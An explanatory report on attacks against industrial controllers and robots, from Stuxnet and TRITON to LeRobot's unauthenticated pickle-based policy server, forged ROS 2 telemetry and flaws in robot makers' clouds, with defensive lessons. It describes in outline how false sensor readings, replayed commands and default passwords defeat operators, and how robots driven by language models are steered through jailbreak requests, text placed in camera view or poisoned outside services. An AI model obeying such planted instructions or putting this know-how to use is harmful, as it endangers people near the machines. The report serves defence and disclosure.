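One version of Stuxnet changed the logic of the PLCs that set the centrifuges' speed. According to the *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) by Falliere, O Murchu and Chien of the security company Symantec, the malware raised the drive frequency from 1,064 to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes and then restored it. About four weeks later it slowed the machines to 2 hertz for 50 minutes. The stress on a spinning rotor grows with the square of its speed, so running it a third faster increases the stress by about three-quarters.

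An earlier version of Stuxnet closed valves to build up gas pressure inside the centrifuges. Ralph Langner, a control-system security specialist, showed in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that this code ran on the controllers meant to protect the centrifuges from overpressure. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while the valves were shut, so the operators saw nothing wrong. The later attack, which changed the centrifuges' speed, also left normal values on the operators' screens.

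Stuxnet infected the workstation software that engineers used to inspect the PLCs. The infected software hid the code that Stuxnet had added, so an engineer who read back a PLC's program would have found nothing wrong.

The physical damage is uncertain because Iran never published a full account. Albright, Brannan and Walrond of the Institute for Science and International Security estimated in 2010 that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in the months around the end of 2009, and they considered Stuxnet a plausible cause. Natanz had no direct internet connection, so the worm probably arrived on removable drives or contractors' computers. Once it reached a workstation, nothing else blocked it, because the PLCs accepted any logic the workstation sent.

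### Valid commands on Ukraine's grid

On 23 December 2015, attackers used Ukrainian electricity companies' own control software to open circuit breakers, while operators watched the cursors move on their screens. The attackers had stolen passwords months earlier. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) reports that about 225,000 customers of three companies lost power for several hours. The attackers didn't need to alter any control logic, because the equipment accepted valid commands from a recognised account.

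The attackers altered equipment that the power companies needed for recovery by overwriting the firmware, or built-in software, of the converters that connected substations to the control rooms. Nobody could repair the converters over the network, so crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Power came back the same day, but the companies kept running parts of their networks manually long afterwards.

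A second attack, in December 2016, cut power from a transmission substation near Kyiv for about an hour. This time, malware issued the commands. Anton Cherepanov of the security company ESET analysed the malware, named Industroyer, in 2017 and found that it could use the standard communication protocols of grid equipment. Designers had created those protocols decades earlier for isolated networks and included no check on who sent a message.

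Industroyer also had a component meant to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect a line when the current becomes dangerous, but a programming error kept it from working. Joe Slowik of the industrial security company Dragos argued in 2019 that the attackers expected engineers to rush to restore power by hand while the relays were disabled, which could have wrecked equipment. Slowik inferred this plan from the code and the order of events, so the attackers' intention is less certain than the outage.

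### TRITON and the safety controller

In August 2017 a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shut down unexpectedly. Investigators from the security firm Mandiant found malware, later called TRITON, that could reprogram the plant's Triconex safety controllers. An attacker had been trying to load new code into these controllers, which were made by Schneider Electric and used only to prevent accidents.

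The operators noticed nothing until the shutdown. The controller has redundant processors that compare their results. Security Boulevard's *New Triton Malware Framework Attacks Critical Infrastructure* (2017) reported that a validation check between redundant units failed and the system safely stopped the process. Mandiant judged, with moderate confidence, that the attackers "inadvertently shut down operations" while developing a way to cause physical damage. The plant lost production, but nobody reported an explosion or an injury.

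Julian Gutmanis, who helped respond to the attack, said in a 2019 conference talk that the safety system had also tripped earlier, in June, and that staff had blamed a mechanical fault. The US government later sanctioned a Russian research institute over the malware and charged one of the institute's programmers.

A Triconex controller has a physical key on its front panel that blocks program changes when turned to "run". Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, drawing on a report by Dragos, says the key was in "program" during the attack. The safety system was also connected to the plant's operations network, against best practice. Keeping the key in "run" or the safety system off that network would have made the attack much harder, and neither required new technology.

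An attacker who controlled both the ordinary controllers and the safety controller could push a process past its limits and suppress the shutdown. Langner's account of the Natanz valves suggests that Stuxnet attacked a protection system about ten years before TRITON, which is usually called the first malware aimed at safety controllers.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and two plants that supply heat and electricity in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only aim was destruction.

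At most of the farms, the attackers logged in to the controllers that handle remote operation, using an account that still had its factory password. They then uploaded corrupted firmware that made the controllers restart endlessly. The grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the turbines and panels kept generating. In two cases the attackers also deleted files from protective relays, which shut down and could not restart.

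Newer versions of the controllers' software could check a digital signature on uploaded firmware, but operators had to turn this check on. None of the affected sites with the feature had done so. According to CERT Polska, the check might not have protected them anyway, because a flaw made it possible to bypass the check until the manufacturer fixed it in a later version.

Investigators needed over three months to work out the attack on the smaller heat and power plant. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, traces the intruders from a wind farm through a private mobile data network run by a grid company. The network's settings let any device on it connect to any other, including a PLC at the heating plant that had a built-in modem and a default password.

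The intruders spent about a week exploring the plant's network. On 29 December they stopped several Siemens PLCs and set passwords that kept the staff from restarting or reprogramming them. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. Contractors were working on site that day, so the plant's managers assumed a contractor had made a mistake and reported the event only for information. The response team suspected an attack because it already knew of the other attacks.

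Staff reset the PLCs to factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups. They started at about 7:30 in the morning, but the intruders stayed in the network until about 10:10. The outage was short, and the 50,000 residents the plant serves kept their heat. The factory reset also deleted the PLCs' logs, which Siemens could not recover.

Investigators disagree about who was responsible, but this makes little difference to the technical findings. The Hacker News (2026) reported that CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, while ESET and Dragos blamed another group with moderate confidence.

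### American waterworks, 2026

The Polish attackers stopped controllers, but intruders in the United States reprogrammed them, which is closer to the danger of a replaced robot policy. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory from the FBI and six other US agencies, updated in July, describes intruders who copied program files from internet-connected PLCs, altered them and loaded them back.

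At one site, the altered file kept the logic that ran the equipment but added logic that overrode the instructions for staying within safe limits. The equipment would have seemed to work normally. The agencies also found false values on operators' displays and changes that disabled shutdown and alarm logic, which allowed systems to become unsafe without warning the operators. They report disruption and financial loss in a few cases, but do not name the sites or describe physical damage.

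A similar campaign in 2023 replaced the logic in at least 75 devices. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research by Unit 42, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, on how the group behind that campaign has developed. In 2023 the group put slogans on operators' screens. It has since spent 18 months setting up servers with genuine engineering software from several manufacturers, so its connections resemble an engineer's normal session. The PLCs were reachable from the internet, so the group did not need to exploit a secret flaw.

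A broader wave of attacks began in late July 2026. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports a federal count of more than 100 exposed systems targeted that month. More than 30 of the affected water systems were in Minnesota, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI. Investigators had not publicly named a culprit by the end of July.

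These intruders mostly changed passwords and network addresses, so utilities could no longer monitor their equipment and sometimes could not control it. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists loss of pressure and flooding among the effects. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) reported that some towns had to tell residents to boil their water. Staff also ran equipment by hand for long periods. At least one organisation also found altered programs after noticing that the ladder logic differed across several of its sites.

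### Two laboratory results

Researchers have shown under controlled conditions that an industrial robot is open to the same kinds of tampering. In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues studied an ABB factory arm. By their definition, a robot controller must move the robot accurately, keep people safe by giving them truthful information and a working emergency stop, and avoid damaging the robot. They showed that someone with access to the controller could violate each of these requirements.

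Small changes to stored parameters were enough to make the robot's tool stray from its programmed path. The robot ran the same task program, but with slightly different settings for calibration or motor control. An error of a few millimetres is hard to see and can still ruin a weld or a machined part. The researchers also showed that an intruder could falsify the status on the handheld control panel, so a worker might step close to a robot that only appeared to be in a safe mode. ABB fixed the flaws the researchers reported.

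Quarta and colleagues show that an attacker could deliberately change a robot's motion by altering settings stored outside the main program. In the accident Tai studied, normalisation limits stored outside the main program also changed the motion.

Biham, Bitan and colleagues built a false engineering workstation that modern Siemens PLCs accepted as genuine (*Rogue7*, 2019). The workstation could verify that it was connected to a PLC, but the PLC could not adequately verify the workstation, so the researchers could load their own program onto the PLC.

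The PLC stored two versions of its program, one for engineers to read and one for the processor to run. *Rogue7* describes an attack that made the two differ, so an engineer who connected with untouched Siemens software would have seen the original program while the PLC ran another. Stuxnet had to infect the engineer's workstation to hide its changes this way. In *Rogue7*, the PLC itself supplied the misleading version, so a clean workstation would not have exposed the attack.

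### What carries over to robots

The most common failure in these cases was that controllers accepted changes from anyone who could reach them. Attackers got into the Polish farms with default passwords, and the PLCs in *Rogue7* could not distinguish a real workstation from a fake one. Monitoring for unusual traffic is a weak substitute for authentication when intruders use the manufacturer's own software. A robot should therefore require proof of who is sending a new policy. Its maker should ship it with that check switched on, because optional security features are usually left off, as the available signature check was at the Polish sites.

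Authentication would not have stopped the 2015 attack in Ukraine, because the attackers used real accounts. A second factor, such as a code from a separate device, would have made the stolen passwords less useful. Requiring two people to approve a change would also help against an insider, although a small utility or a four-person robotics firm may struggle to staff this.

Operators at Natanz could not quickly tell that their readings were false, because the readings passed through the system under attack. A separate vibration or speed sensor, wired to its own display, could have contradicted them. Similarly, a wall camera can provide an independent check on a robot whose status reports pass through a compromised computer. Comparing machines also works well for detecting tampering. The American organisation discovered its altered programs because its sites no longer matched, and the owner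 of twenty identical robots could compare their software in the same way.

The American incidents are the strongest evidence for a physically separate safety layer. The shutdown and alarm logic was in the same program as the ordinary control logic, so an intruder who could replace the program file could remove these protections. A speed cap stored with a robot's policy has the same weakness, because anyone who can swap the policy can also swap the cap. TRITON shows that a separate safety controller is not enough if it is networked to other systems and its key is in the wrong position. But the Triconex controller's internal comparison worked, and the plant stopped safely even though the attackers had studied it. This is a good reason to use safety hardware that shuts a machine down when its own checks disagree, even though such hardware will sometimes stop a machine unnecessarily.

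The connection engineers use to reach a machine needs as much protection as the machine. CERT Polska advises plants to trust a private mobile network no more than the internet if they can't control or verify its security. Robot owners may also put too much trust in a private 5G network, like the one Pohland and colleagues used in their tests, because it sounds closed to outsiders. The FBI warns that when a contractor gives many customers similar networks, an attacker who succeeds against one can repeat the attack on the others. A robot maker's fleet is even more uniform, because every unit usually has the same software and update server.

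The Polish heating plant was running again quickly because it had backups of its control programs, while the Ukrainian companies had to send crews out because the attackers had ruined the converters. *Rogue7* and the American cases show why a backup needs checking before use, and the FBI tells utilities to verify that it contains no malicious logic. Robot owners who keep an old checkpoint and its manifest should store them offline, with a way to load them that doesn't depend on the maker's cloud. Staff should copy the logs before they reset anything, if the delay wouldn't endanger anyone. The Polish plant was right to put heating first, but it lost evidence that might have shortened a three-month investigation.

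*Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* repeats US agencies' advice to plan for devices that stop working entirely. A hospital that relies on delivery robots, for example, would need people who can push the trolleys if the robots failed.

### Where the comparison fails

Engineers can read ladder logic, so if an update adds a rung that overrides a pressure limit, a competent reviewer can find it and question it. But no reviewer can tell from a neural network's weights whether a retrained robot will still slow down near a child.

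A hash can reveal that somebody has altered a checkpoint without anyone having to understand the weights. Reading a PLC's program does not always reveal tampering either, as Stuxnet and *Rogue7* both showed. Unreadable weights are a bigger problem when the change is authorised, because the hash still matches if an insider signs a harmful policy or a maker ships a faulty one in good faith. The owner must then rely on tests, which may never include the conditions that trigger deliberately hidden behaviour.

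A PLC stores its program locally and keeps running it when the network fails, which is why the Polish wind farms kept generating electricity after they lost contact with the grid companies. A robot whose policy runs on a remote server soon stops if it loses the connection. Attackers can therefore halt a warehouse full of such robots by cutting the connection, which takes far less skill than rewriting a program.

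The same dependence can help the defender. Altered logic stays in a PLC after the intruder has left, and disconnecting the PLC from the network does not remove it. If the harm comes from a policy server, disconnecting the robot stops new harmful commands at once, and the robot comes to rest after its current chunk of actions if its local software is sound. This helps only where stopping is safe, as it usually is for an arm over a table but not for a humanoid on a staircase or a robot holding up a patient.

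The physical key on a PLC has no exact equivalent for a remote policy. The FBI recommends leaving the key switch in "run" except during updates, which is practical because a pump's logic may stay the same for years. It also recommends that engineers check the program before turning the key, since the switch would preserve a malicious program too. In a robot, locking the local software would still let the remote policy command any movement, and locking the policy itself would prevent the frequent updates that developers want. A key could still protect settings that rarely change, such as speed and force limits and the list of servers from which the robot accepts commands. A factory could manage that with a few dozen robots, but a company that makes thousands of household robots could not send someone to every home to turn a key.

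The 2015 attack in Ukraine resembles the takeover of a policy server more closely than Stuxnet does, because the equipment's own program was intact and harmful commands arrived through the proper channel in the proper form. The breakers had no way to check whether opening would cause harm, and a robot's local controller is no better equipped to check a well-formed action chunk.

Industrial sabotage has also required extensive specialised knowledge. Stuxnet's developers had to understand how centrifuges break, and TRITON's attackers accidentally shut down the plant despite their preparation. An intruder who could change the written instruction given to a vision-language-action (VLA) model would need to know much less about the machine, but could not rely on the model to carry out the instruction correctly.

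Among these industrial cases, only Stuxnet is widely believed to have destroyed large numbers of machines, and none is known to have killed anyone. Most of the attackers caused outages. Attacks on robots will probably follow the same pattern, stopping or locking robots far more often than making them move dangerously. But industrial equipment such as pumps is usually fenced off, while many of the new robots work within arm's reach of people, so a rare attack that alters motion could injure someone before an operator notices.

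## Weaknesses in policy servers and in the messages they exchange with robots

The policy server in LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics library, did not check who was contacting it in any version up to 0.5.1, the newest release in April 2026. An intruder who could reach the server would have needed no password and could have done much more than send it bad data.

### The LeRobot flaw

LeRobot's policy server exchanges observations and actions with the robot client, a second program on the computer attached to the robot. Both programs accepted data over unencrypted connections without authentication (proof of who is sending). NIST (2026), the US standards agency, lists this flaw in its national vulnerability database as CVE-2026-25874.

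Both programs also unpacked this data with pickle, a Python format for storing and sending objects. A pickle message can include code, which the receiving computer runs as it unpacks the message. An outsider who could get a message to either program could therefore run their own code on that computer.

An intruder on the server could copy models and passwords, crash the service, or change the actions it sends to every connected robot. According to The Hacker News, the security company Resecurity warned that such servers often have wide access to internal networks and expensive computing hardware.

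The flaw in the client is more dangerous to people near the robot. A client contacts the server and waits for a reply, so an intruder would have to control the server, impersonate it or intercept the connection. An intruder who succeeded would control the computer wired to the robot. Disconnecting the network stops a remote policy, but it might not stop software already running on that computer. A single compromised server could also infect the computer of every robot that requested actions from it.

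MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), the flaw's official record, gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. An attack works over the network, is not complex, and needs neither an account nor a mistake by a user. The score covers only damage to the computers that run LeRobot, and the record leaves the optional safety rating undefined, so the score would be the same for a tabletop arm and a machine strong enough to break a wrist. A day after the record appeared, CISA noted a public demonstration of the flaw but no known attacks, and judged that attackers could exploit the flaw automatically.

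A researcher who goes by chenpinji had reported the problem in December 2025. The maintainers acknowledged the risk in January and said this part of the code was experimental and needed to be almost completely rewritten. Steven Palma, the project's technical lead, called LeRobot "primarily a research and prototyping tool" and promised to focus more on security as more people used it in production. Valentin Lobstein of the security company VulnCheck found the same flaw independently and published details in April. Lobstein pointed out that Hugging Face had created a safer format, Safetensors, because pickle is dangerous for machine-learning data. LeRobot's developers had also added code comments to silence an automatic checker's warnings about pickle.

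Palma's reply is reasonable for a free tool run on one computer at a workbench, but Trossen Robotics' *Async Inference*, a tutorial from a company that sells robot arms, recommends LeRobot's server for large models such as π0, and an arm in a laboratory can still hit the person next to it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-10772* (2025), a September notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, had already warned of missing authentication in LeRobot's remote-control software for LeKiwi, a small wheeled robot. That flaw was less severe, at 5.3, because an attacker had to be on the same local network. According to the notice, the vendor never responded to the report.

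The maintainers planned a fix for version 0.6.0, which came out on 7 July 2026, but public records don't show whether that version or a later one contains it. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026) announces new models, a new tool for deploying policies and "hundreds of bug fixes" but doesn't mention this flaw. On 16 July, OSV's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, listed 0.5.1 as the last affected version and gave no fixed version. That limit dates from April, before 0.6.0 was released, so it doesn't show that 0.6.0 is safe.

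Users therefore have to check the release notes or code of the version they run, and should keep the server off shared networks until they have. They should also check what any fix covers. Replacing pickle would stop intruders from running their own code, but without authentication they could still send false observations to the server or false actions to the robot.

### Who may connect, and who chooses the policy

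The example server in *Asynchronous Inference*, Hugging Face's setup guide for LeRobot, accepts connections only from programs on the same computer. The guide also describes running the server on a separate machine, which requires a different address, but it includes no instructions for authentication or encryption. A user who changes this one setting can open the server to messages from every device on a university network.

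The server starts without a policy. When a robot client connects, it specifies the policy and chunk length, and the server runs that policy. This is convenient for researchers who switch models often, but it also lets anyone who can connect choose the policy.

The possible harm depends on how the owner uses the server. If several robots shared a server that didn't keep their policies separate, an outsider could replace the policy controlling somebody else's robot arm. The arm might then fail at its task, or move much too far, as in Tai's example of normalisation limits from the wrong dataset. Even with separate policies, an outsider could load a very large model and slow the server down until the robots ran out of actions.

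The robot also needs to verify that it has reached the right server, because a false server could return any actions. TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary websites, normally proves the server's identity to the client. The server can identify the robot only if the operator also gives each robot its own certificate or key. A system with only one of these checks has the same weakness as the Siemens PLCs in *Rogue7*.

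Other policy servers use different protocols. Jülg and colleagues compared their own server, VLAgents, with three others:

| Policy server | How it exchanges messages |
|---|---|
| LeRobot | gRPC, a system for calling functions on another computer |
| openpi, for the π0 family | WebSocket, which keeps a two-way connection open |
| OpenVLA | HTTP, the basic protocol of the web |
| VLAgents | RPyC, a Python library for calling functions on another computer |

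All of these protocols can run over an encrypted connection if a developer sets one up, but the protocol alone does not determine who may connect. Jülg and colleagues found that VLAgents exchanged images and actions about three times as fast as the other servers they tested, but their paper doesn't discuss authentication or encryption. Since a remote client can load or reset a model in VLAgents, an operator should find out who can connect before putting the server on a shared network.

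Speed is a poor reason to leave encryption off. The cameras on Pohland and colleagues' two small robot arms produced about 12.5 megabytes a second (100 megabits). One core of a modern desktop processor can encrypt more than a gigabyte a second, so encrypting this traffic would use about 1% of that core's time. Setting up the encrypted connection adds a single short delay.

### Reading, changing and replaying messages

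If the connection is not encrypted, anyone with access to the network path can watch through the robot's cameras. In a home, they could see people undressing or typing a password. Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) point out in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* that the traffic also reveals where the robot is and what it is doing. Their paper analyses the security of a wheeled robot that gets its commands from a nearby server, which gets its plans from a language model in the cloud.

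An outsider who can change messages can misdirect the robot in several ways. If they shift a cup a few centimetres in the camera image, the robot will reach for the wrong place even though its policy is sound, and checking the policy's files would reveal nothing wrong. More directly, they could change the actions sent to the robot. They could also change the status reports that the robot sends back. If they alter a report to show that the robot has got round an obstacle when it hasn't, the server will plan the next movement from the wrong position.

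Blocking messages doesn't always stop a robot. Nagaraja and colleagues warn that a robot without a fail-safe may keep carrying out its last action indefinitely. If the last command was a position, an arm moves there and stops. If it was a speed and the controller keeps applying it, an arm moves until it reaches the end of its range or hits something, and a wheeled robot keeps rolling. A robot that takes speed commands therefore needs a local timer that sets the speed to zero when messages stop.

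In a replay attack, an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. A command to lower a tool onto a table may be safe when the table is clear but dangerous a minute later, when someone's hand is there. A digital signature doesn't prevent this on its own, because the old message's signature is still valid.

The effect of a replay also depends on how the policy expresses its actions. If a chunk lowers the tool by 10 centimetres from its current position, three replays would lower it by 30 centimetres. If the chunk instead gives fixed positions, each replay sends the tool back to the same place. An outsider could also replay old camera images of an empty table, and the policy would then plan as if the table were still empty.

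TLS prevents most replays because it numbers the messages within a connection and uses new keys for each connection. Replays can become possible again when a gateway stores signed messages and forwards them over its own connections. Numbering the signed messages lets a robot reject duplicates, but it doesn't show whether somebody has delayed a message.

A robot can guard against late messages by putting a fresh random number in each observation and accepting actions only if an authenticated reply contains that number and arrives within, say, 300 milliseconds by the robot's own clock. This adds very little data and doesn't depend on the server's clock. But the robot would also reject legitimate action chunks during the network delays of several seconds that Nguyen and colleagues describe. An arm over a table should reject them, because chunks that old no longer match the scene.

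### Harmful commands that arrive through the proper channel

A secure connection protects whatever the server sends, including a bad command. Nagaraja and colleagues found six points where untrusted data enters their robot system.

| Where data crosses | What an outsider might do there |
|---|---|
| Between the user and the nearby server | Log in as the user, or add hidden instructions to a task |
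| Between the nearby server and the cloud model | Replace a safe plan, or redirect requests to a false model |
| From a fixed camera to the nearby server | Substitute other video, or remove an obstacle from the picture |
| From outside services, such as maps | Supply false data, or text that the model treats as an instruction |
| Between the nearby server and the robot | Change, replay or block commands and status reports |
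| Between the robot and its surroundings | Put up deceptive signs, or send false GPS signals |

They then describe three ways to make a robot move unsafely. In the first, a user words a request so that it overrides the model's safety rules. In the second, somebody places text in view of a camera. The vision software includes the text in its description of the scene, and the language model may treat it as an instruction. In the third, the cloud model consults an outside service that an attacker has compromised and finds a note saying that robots may ignore obstacles in the area. The model's provider handles that lookup, so the robot's owner has no record of it.

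On all three routes, the robot finally receives a correctly formed command from the right server. Encryption would deliver it intact.

Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lack of any independent check between the user's request and the robot's motors. But they designed the system they analyzed and gave it no such check, so the analysis can't show how many real robots lack one. They also did no physical tests. The route through a user's request has the best support, because RoboPAIR, an earlier project they cite, got robots controlled by language models to take harmful physical actions. The analysis doesn't cover tampering with the model's training or attackers who already have privileged access.

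They also found that no part of the system kept a tamper-evident log, so after an accident investigators could not tell whether the operator, the model, a camera or someone on the network had caused the movement. A complete log would be large, since video at 100 megabits a second takes up 45 gigabytes an hour. A robot could more easily log every action and keep only the last few minutes of video.

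### What ROS 2's security features cover

Inside many robots, programs exchange messages through ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), free software that runs on top of an ordinary operating system. For example, a camera program publishes images on a named channel, and any program that needs the images subscribes to that channel. If the security features are off, another program that can reach the same network can usually read the images or publish its own motor commands.

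The security features, known as SROS 2, give programs certificates that prove their identity, limit which channels each program may use, and encrypt messages. This protects against eavesdropping and forged messages on the network. SROS 2 doesn't cover the connection to a policy server such as LeRobot's, because that connection uses gRPC, which runs outside ROS 2. A robot with SROS 2 turned on could therefore still receive unencrypted actions from the server.

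ROS 2 leaves these features off until a developer enables them, probably for practical reasons. Somebody has to create and distribute the keys and set permissions for each program, then update them whenever the software changes. A missing permission can stop two programs from communicating, which can look like a broken sensor. In a research lab where people add programs every week, this is a lot of work to protect a network that everyone assumes is private.

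### False telemetry from the robot's own computer

Even when SROS 2 is enabled, it can't establish that a message is true. Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Seeing is Not Believing*, using a Franka arm whose computer ran ROS 2. They made the arm do something other than its assigned task while its telemetry, the readings it sends about its own state, showed the task going normally.

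Shen and colleagues assumed that the attacker had got a malicious program onto the robot's computer by hiding it in a third-party software package, and that the program had only an ordinary user's rights. The attacker had no stolen keys or physical access, and did not alter ROS 2 or the arm's built-in software. The researchers also assumed that whoever checked the robot's work relied on its telemetry and had no separate sensor watching the arm.

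To judge how easily such a package might spread, they examined 4,429 ready-made software bundles for ROS. Bundles from outside the main verified publishers accounted for 7.6 million of 74.7 million downloads, or about 10%. They stress that this doesn't mean any of those bundles are malicious.

The program changed messages before SROS 2 authenticated and encrypted them, so the false readings left the computer with valid credentials. An attacker steered the real arm from a keyboard while a simulated arm carried out the assigned task and supplied the false readings. The policy received these readings too and kept planning as if it still controlled the real arm.

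Shen and colleagues ran a pick-and-place task 100 times with SROS 2 and 100 times without it. In every run, the arm carried out unauthorised movements while the operator's display showed normal work. Genuine readings are 33 milliseconds apart, and the false ones arrived less than 3 milliseconds late, with none missing. The paper's figures for the variation in timing range from 2 to 4 milliseconds, and even the largest would be hard to notice.

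They also tested four automatic checks that compare telemetry with the behaviour of a real arm. Unmodified simulator readings failed most of the checks, partly because they lacked the slight tremor that a real arm has even at rest. The researchers then made the simulated motion more realistic and repeated the tests.

| What the check looked for | Simulator readings that passed | Realistic readings that passed |
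|---|---|---|
| Values outside the normal range | 97% | 98% |
| Speeds that don't match changes in position | 11% | 100% |
| Joints that don't tremble together as real ones do | 5% | 95% |
| Unusual patterns over time | 13% | 87% |

These checks would catch a careless attacker but few careful ones. The check for patterns over time still helps against repeated attacks. If it catches 13% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one alarm in five attempts is 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50%. But Shen and colleagues don't report how often the checks flag genuine readings, and a factory would soon switch off a check that kept stopping robots sending genuine readings.

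Stuxnet replayed recorded readings, so an operator could in principle have noticed the repetition. The Franka arm's false readings would not repeat in that way because they followed the task the arm was supposed to be doing.

The forgery of camera images was more limited. Shen and colleagues used an image-generating model to make still pictures that showed the task finished and the object in the right place, but they report no success rate for them. They consider it impractical to forge live video from several cameras at once, but they also think checking every live feed in a warehouse would cost too much. Anyone standing near the arm or watching a separate wall camera would have seen it doing the wrong thing.

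Shen and colleagues reported the problem to the ROS 2 developers, who discussed it at a project committee meeting. The researchers propose that a protected chip at the sensor sign each reading, with a counter to prevent replay. Anyone checking the telemetry could then detect false readings, but the malicious program could still move the arm by changing commands on their way to it. The attacker could not reach the arm's built-in software, so any speed or force limits there would still have applied. The experiment didn't test whether such limits would have prevented a harmful movement.

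## How flaws in makers' clouds and setup channels exposed whole fleets

An intruder on one laboratory's policy server can reach only the robots that use it, but a robot maker usually runs a single cloud service for all the robots it has sold. The phone app, remote controls and software updates all go through that service. Since September 2025, researchers have found serious flaws in several of these services and in the wireless channels owners use to set up new robots.

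### Identity and permission

Authentication establishes who is sending a request, and authorisation determines what that sender may do and to which robot. If a hotel gave every guest a genuine key card that opened all the rooms, its authorisation would fail even though its authentication worked.

A cloud service for robots should accept a request only if its records show that the sender may perform that action on that robot. Some services confirm that the sender is a real customer or device but don't check whether that sender may control the robot in question. One valid credential then gives access to every robot on the service. An attacker may not have to steal a credential, because accounts are often free and anyone can buy a robot.

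LeRobot's policy server did not check who was connecting, but each laboratory ran its own copy, so an intruder had to find each server separately. A maker's cloud can put far more robots at risk even with much better authentication, because one flaw can expose the whole fleet.

Permissions also have to change during a robot's life. When a robot is resold, the buyer needs control and the previous owner should lose it. A repair technician may need access for an afternoon. The maker therefore has to keep a reliable record of who owns each robot, which is more work than checking a password.

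### Shark's vacuums

A researcher who goes by tokay0 took apart a Shark robot vacuum and extracted its certificate, the digital file that proves the vacuum's identity to Shark's service on Amazon's cloud. Each vacuum receives commands through its own channel, which Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares to a private inbox. Shark's access rules were too broad, so anyone with one vacuum's certificate could also send commands to other vacuums in the same cloud region.

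Edwin Shuttleworth, a penetration tester quoted in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026), calls this a common design mistake. The certificate correctly identified the vacuum it belonged to, but the cloud then gave that vacuum access to everyone else's. Shuttleworth adds that testing the vacuum and the cloud separately could have missed how serious the combination was.

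tokay0 used the first vacuum's certificate to take over a second one, a different Shark model. According to CyberInsider (2026), tokay0 could drive it around and read its stored Wi-Fi password and home map. Models with a camera also gave access to live video. tokay0 owned both machines.

tokay0 made the fleet estimate by watching messages in one cloud region for 24 hours and saw 1,517,605 serial numbers. Of those devices, 673,816 (44%) sent replies suggesting they supported the command feature. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) notes that tokay0 observed these devices but did not test them individually. It also reports no public evidence that attackers used the flaw against customers.

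tokay0 found it hard to say how many certificates had the excessive permissions, and an older firmware version on another Shark vacuum had stricter ones. That uncertainty matters less than it seems. An attacker needs only one certificate with broad permissions, so the number of possible victims depends on how many vacuums would carry out the command. The replies are reasonable evidence of that, though weaker than a test would be.

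SharkNinja, the manufacturer, could have found the fault by trying to command one of its own vacuums with another's certificate. The older version of its cloud rules was stricter, so the company would need to repeat the test whenever it changed them. It could also have watched for unusual traffic, such as one vacuum receiving messages meant for a million others.

### Unitree's setup channel

The owner of a new robot typically sends it a Wi-Fi password from a phone over Bluetooth. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that strangers could use this setup channel to take over four Unitree models: the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that Unitree had built fixed encryption keys into the robots, and that Makris had published those keys in July. Anyone nearby could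 therefore use them to pass as the owner. A second fault, in how the robots handled the Wi-Fi details they received, then gave the sender full control.

The flaw had a wide reach because all four models use firmware from a common codebase, as recorded in NVD (2025), the US vulnerability database. An attacker had to be within Bluetooth range, but Makris and Finisterre warned that an infected robot could find and infect others nearby automatically.

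The researchers did not publish a demonstration of the infection spreading; their public proof of concept only rebooted a robot. GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a copy of the flaw's official record, lists a proof of concept but rates the attack as not automatable, which is hard to reconcile with a self-spreading infection. The researchers knew the robots better than whoever assigned the rating, but neither source shows how far an infection would have spread.

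Makris and Finisterre contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the pair publicly disclosed the flaws, Unitree announced that it had finished most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

### The key Unitree's cloud gave away

In 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme found another way into the EDU version of the G1 humanoid. A nearby device could request the robot's secret key, but the robot sent it only in encrypted form, and only Unitree's cloud could decrypt it. But according to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), the cloud decrypted the key for any logged-in Unitree account, whether or not the account holder owned the robot.

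Laflamme combined the key with other flaws to gain full control of the computer that runs the G1's movement. Laflamme says an intruder could then replace the AI models on the robot, tamper with its movement logic and disable collision detection on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms). An intruder could therefore swap a robot's policy without accessing a policy server or the maker's update system.

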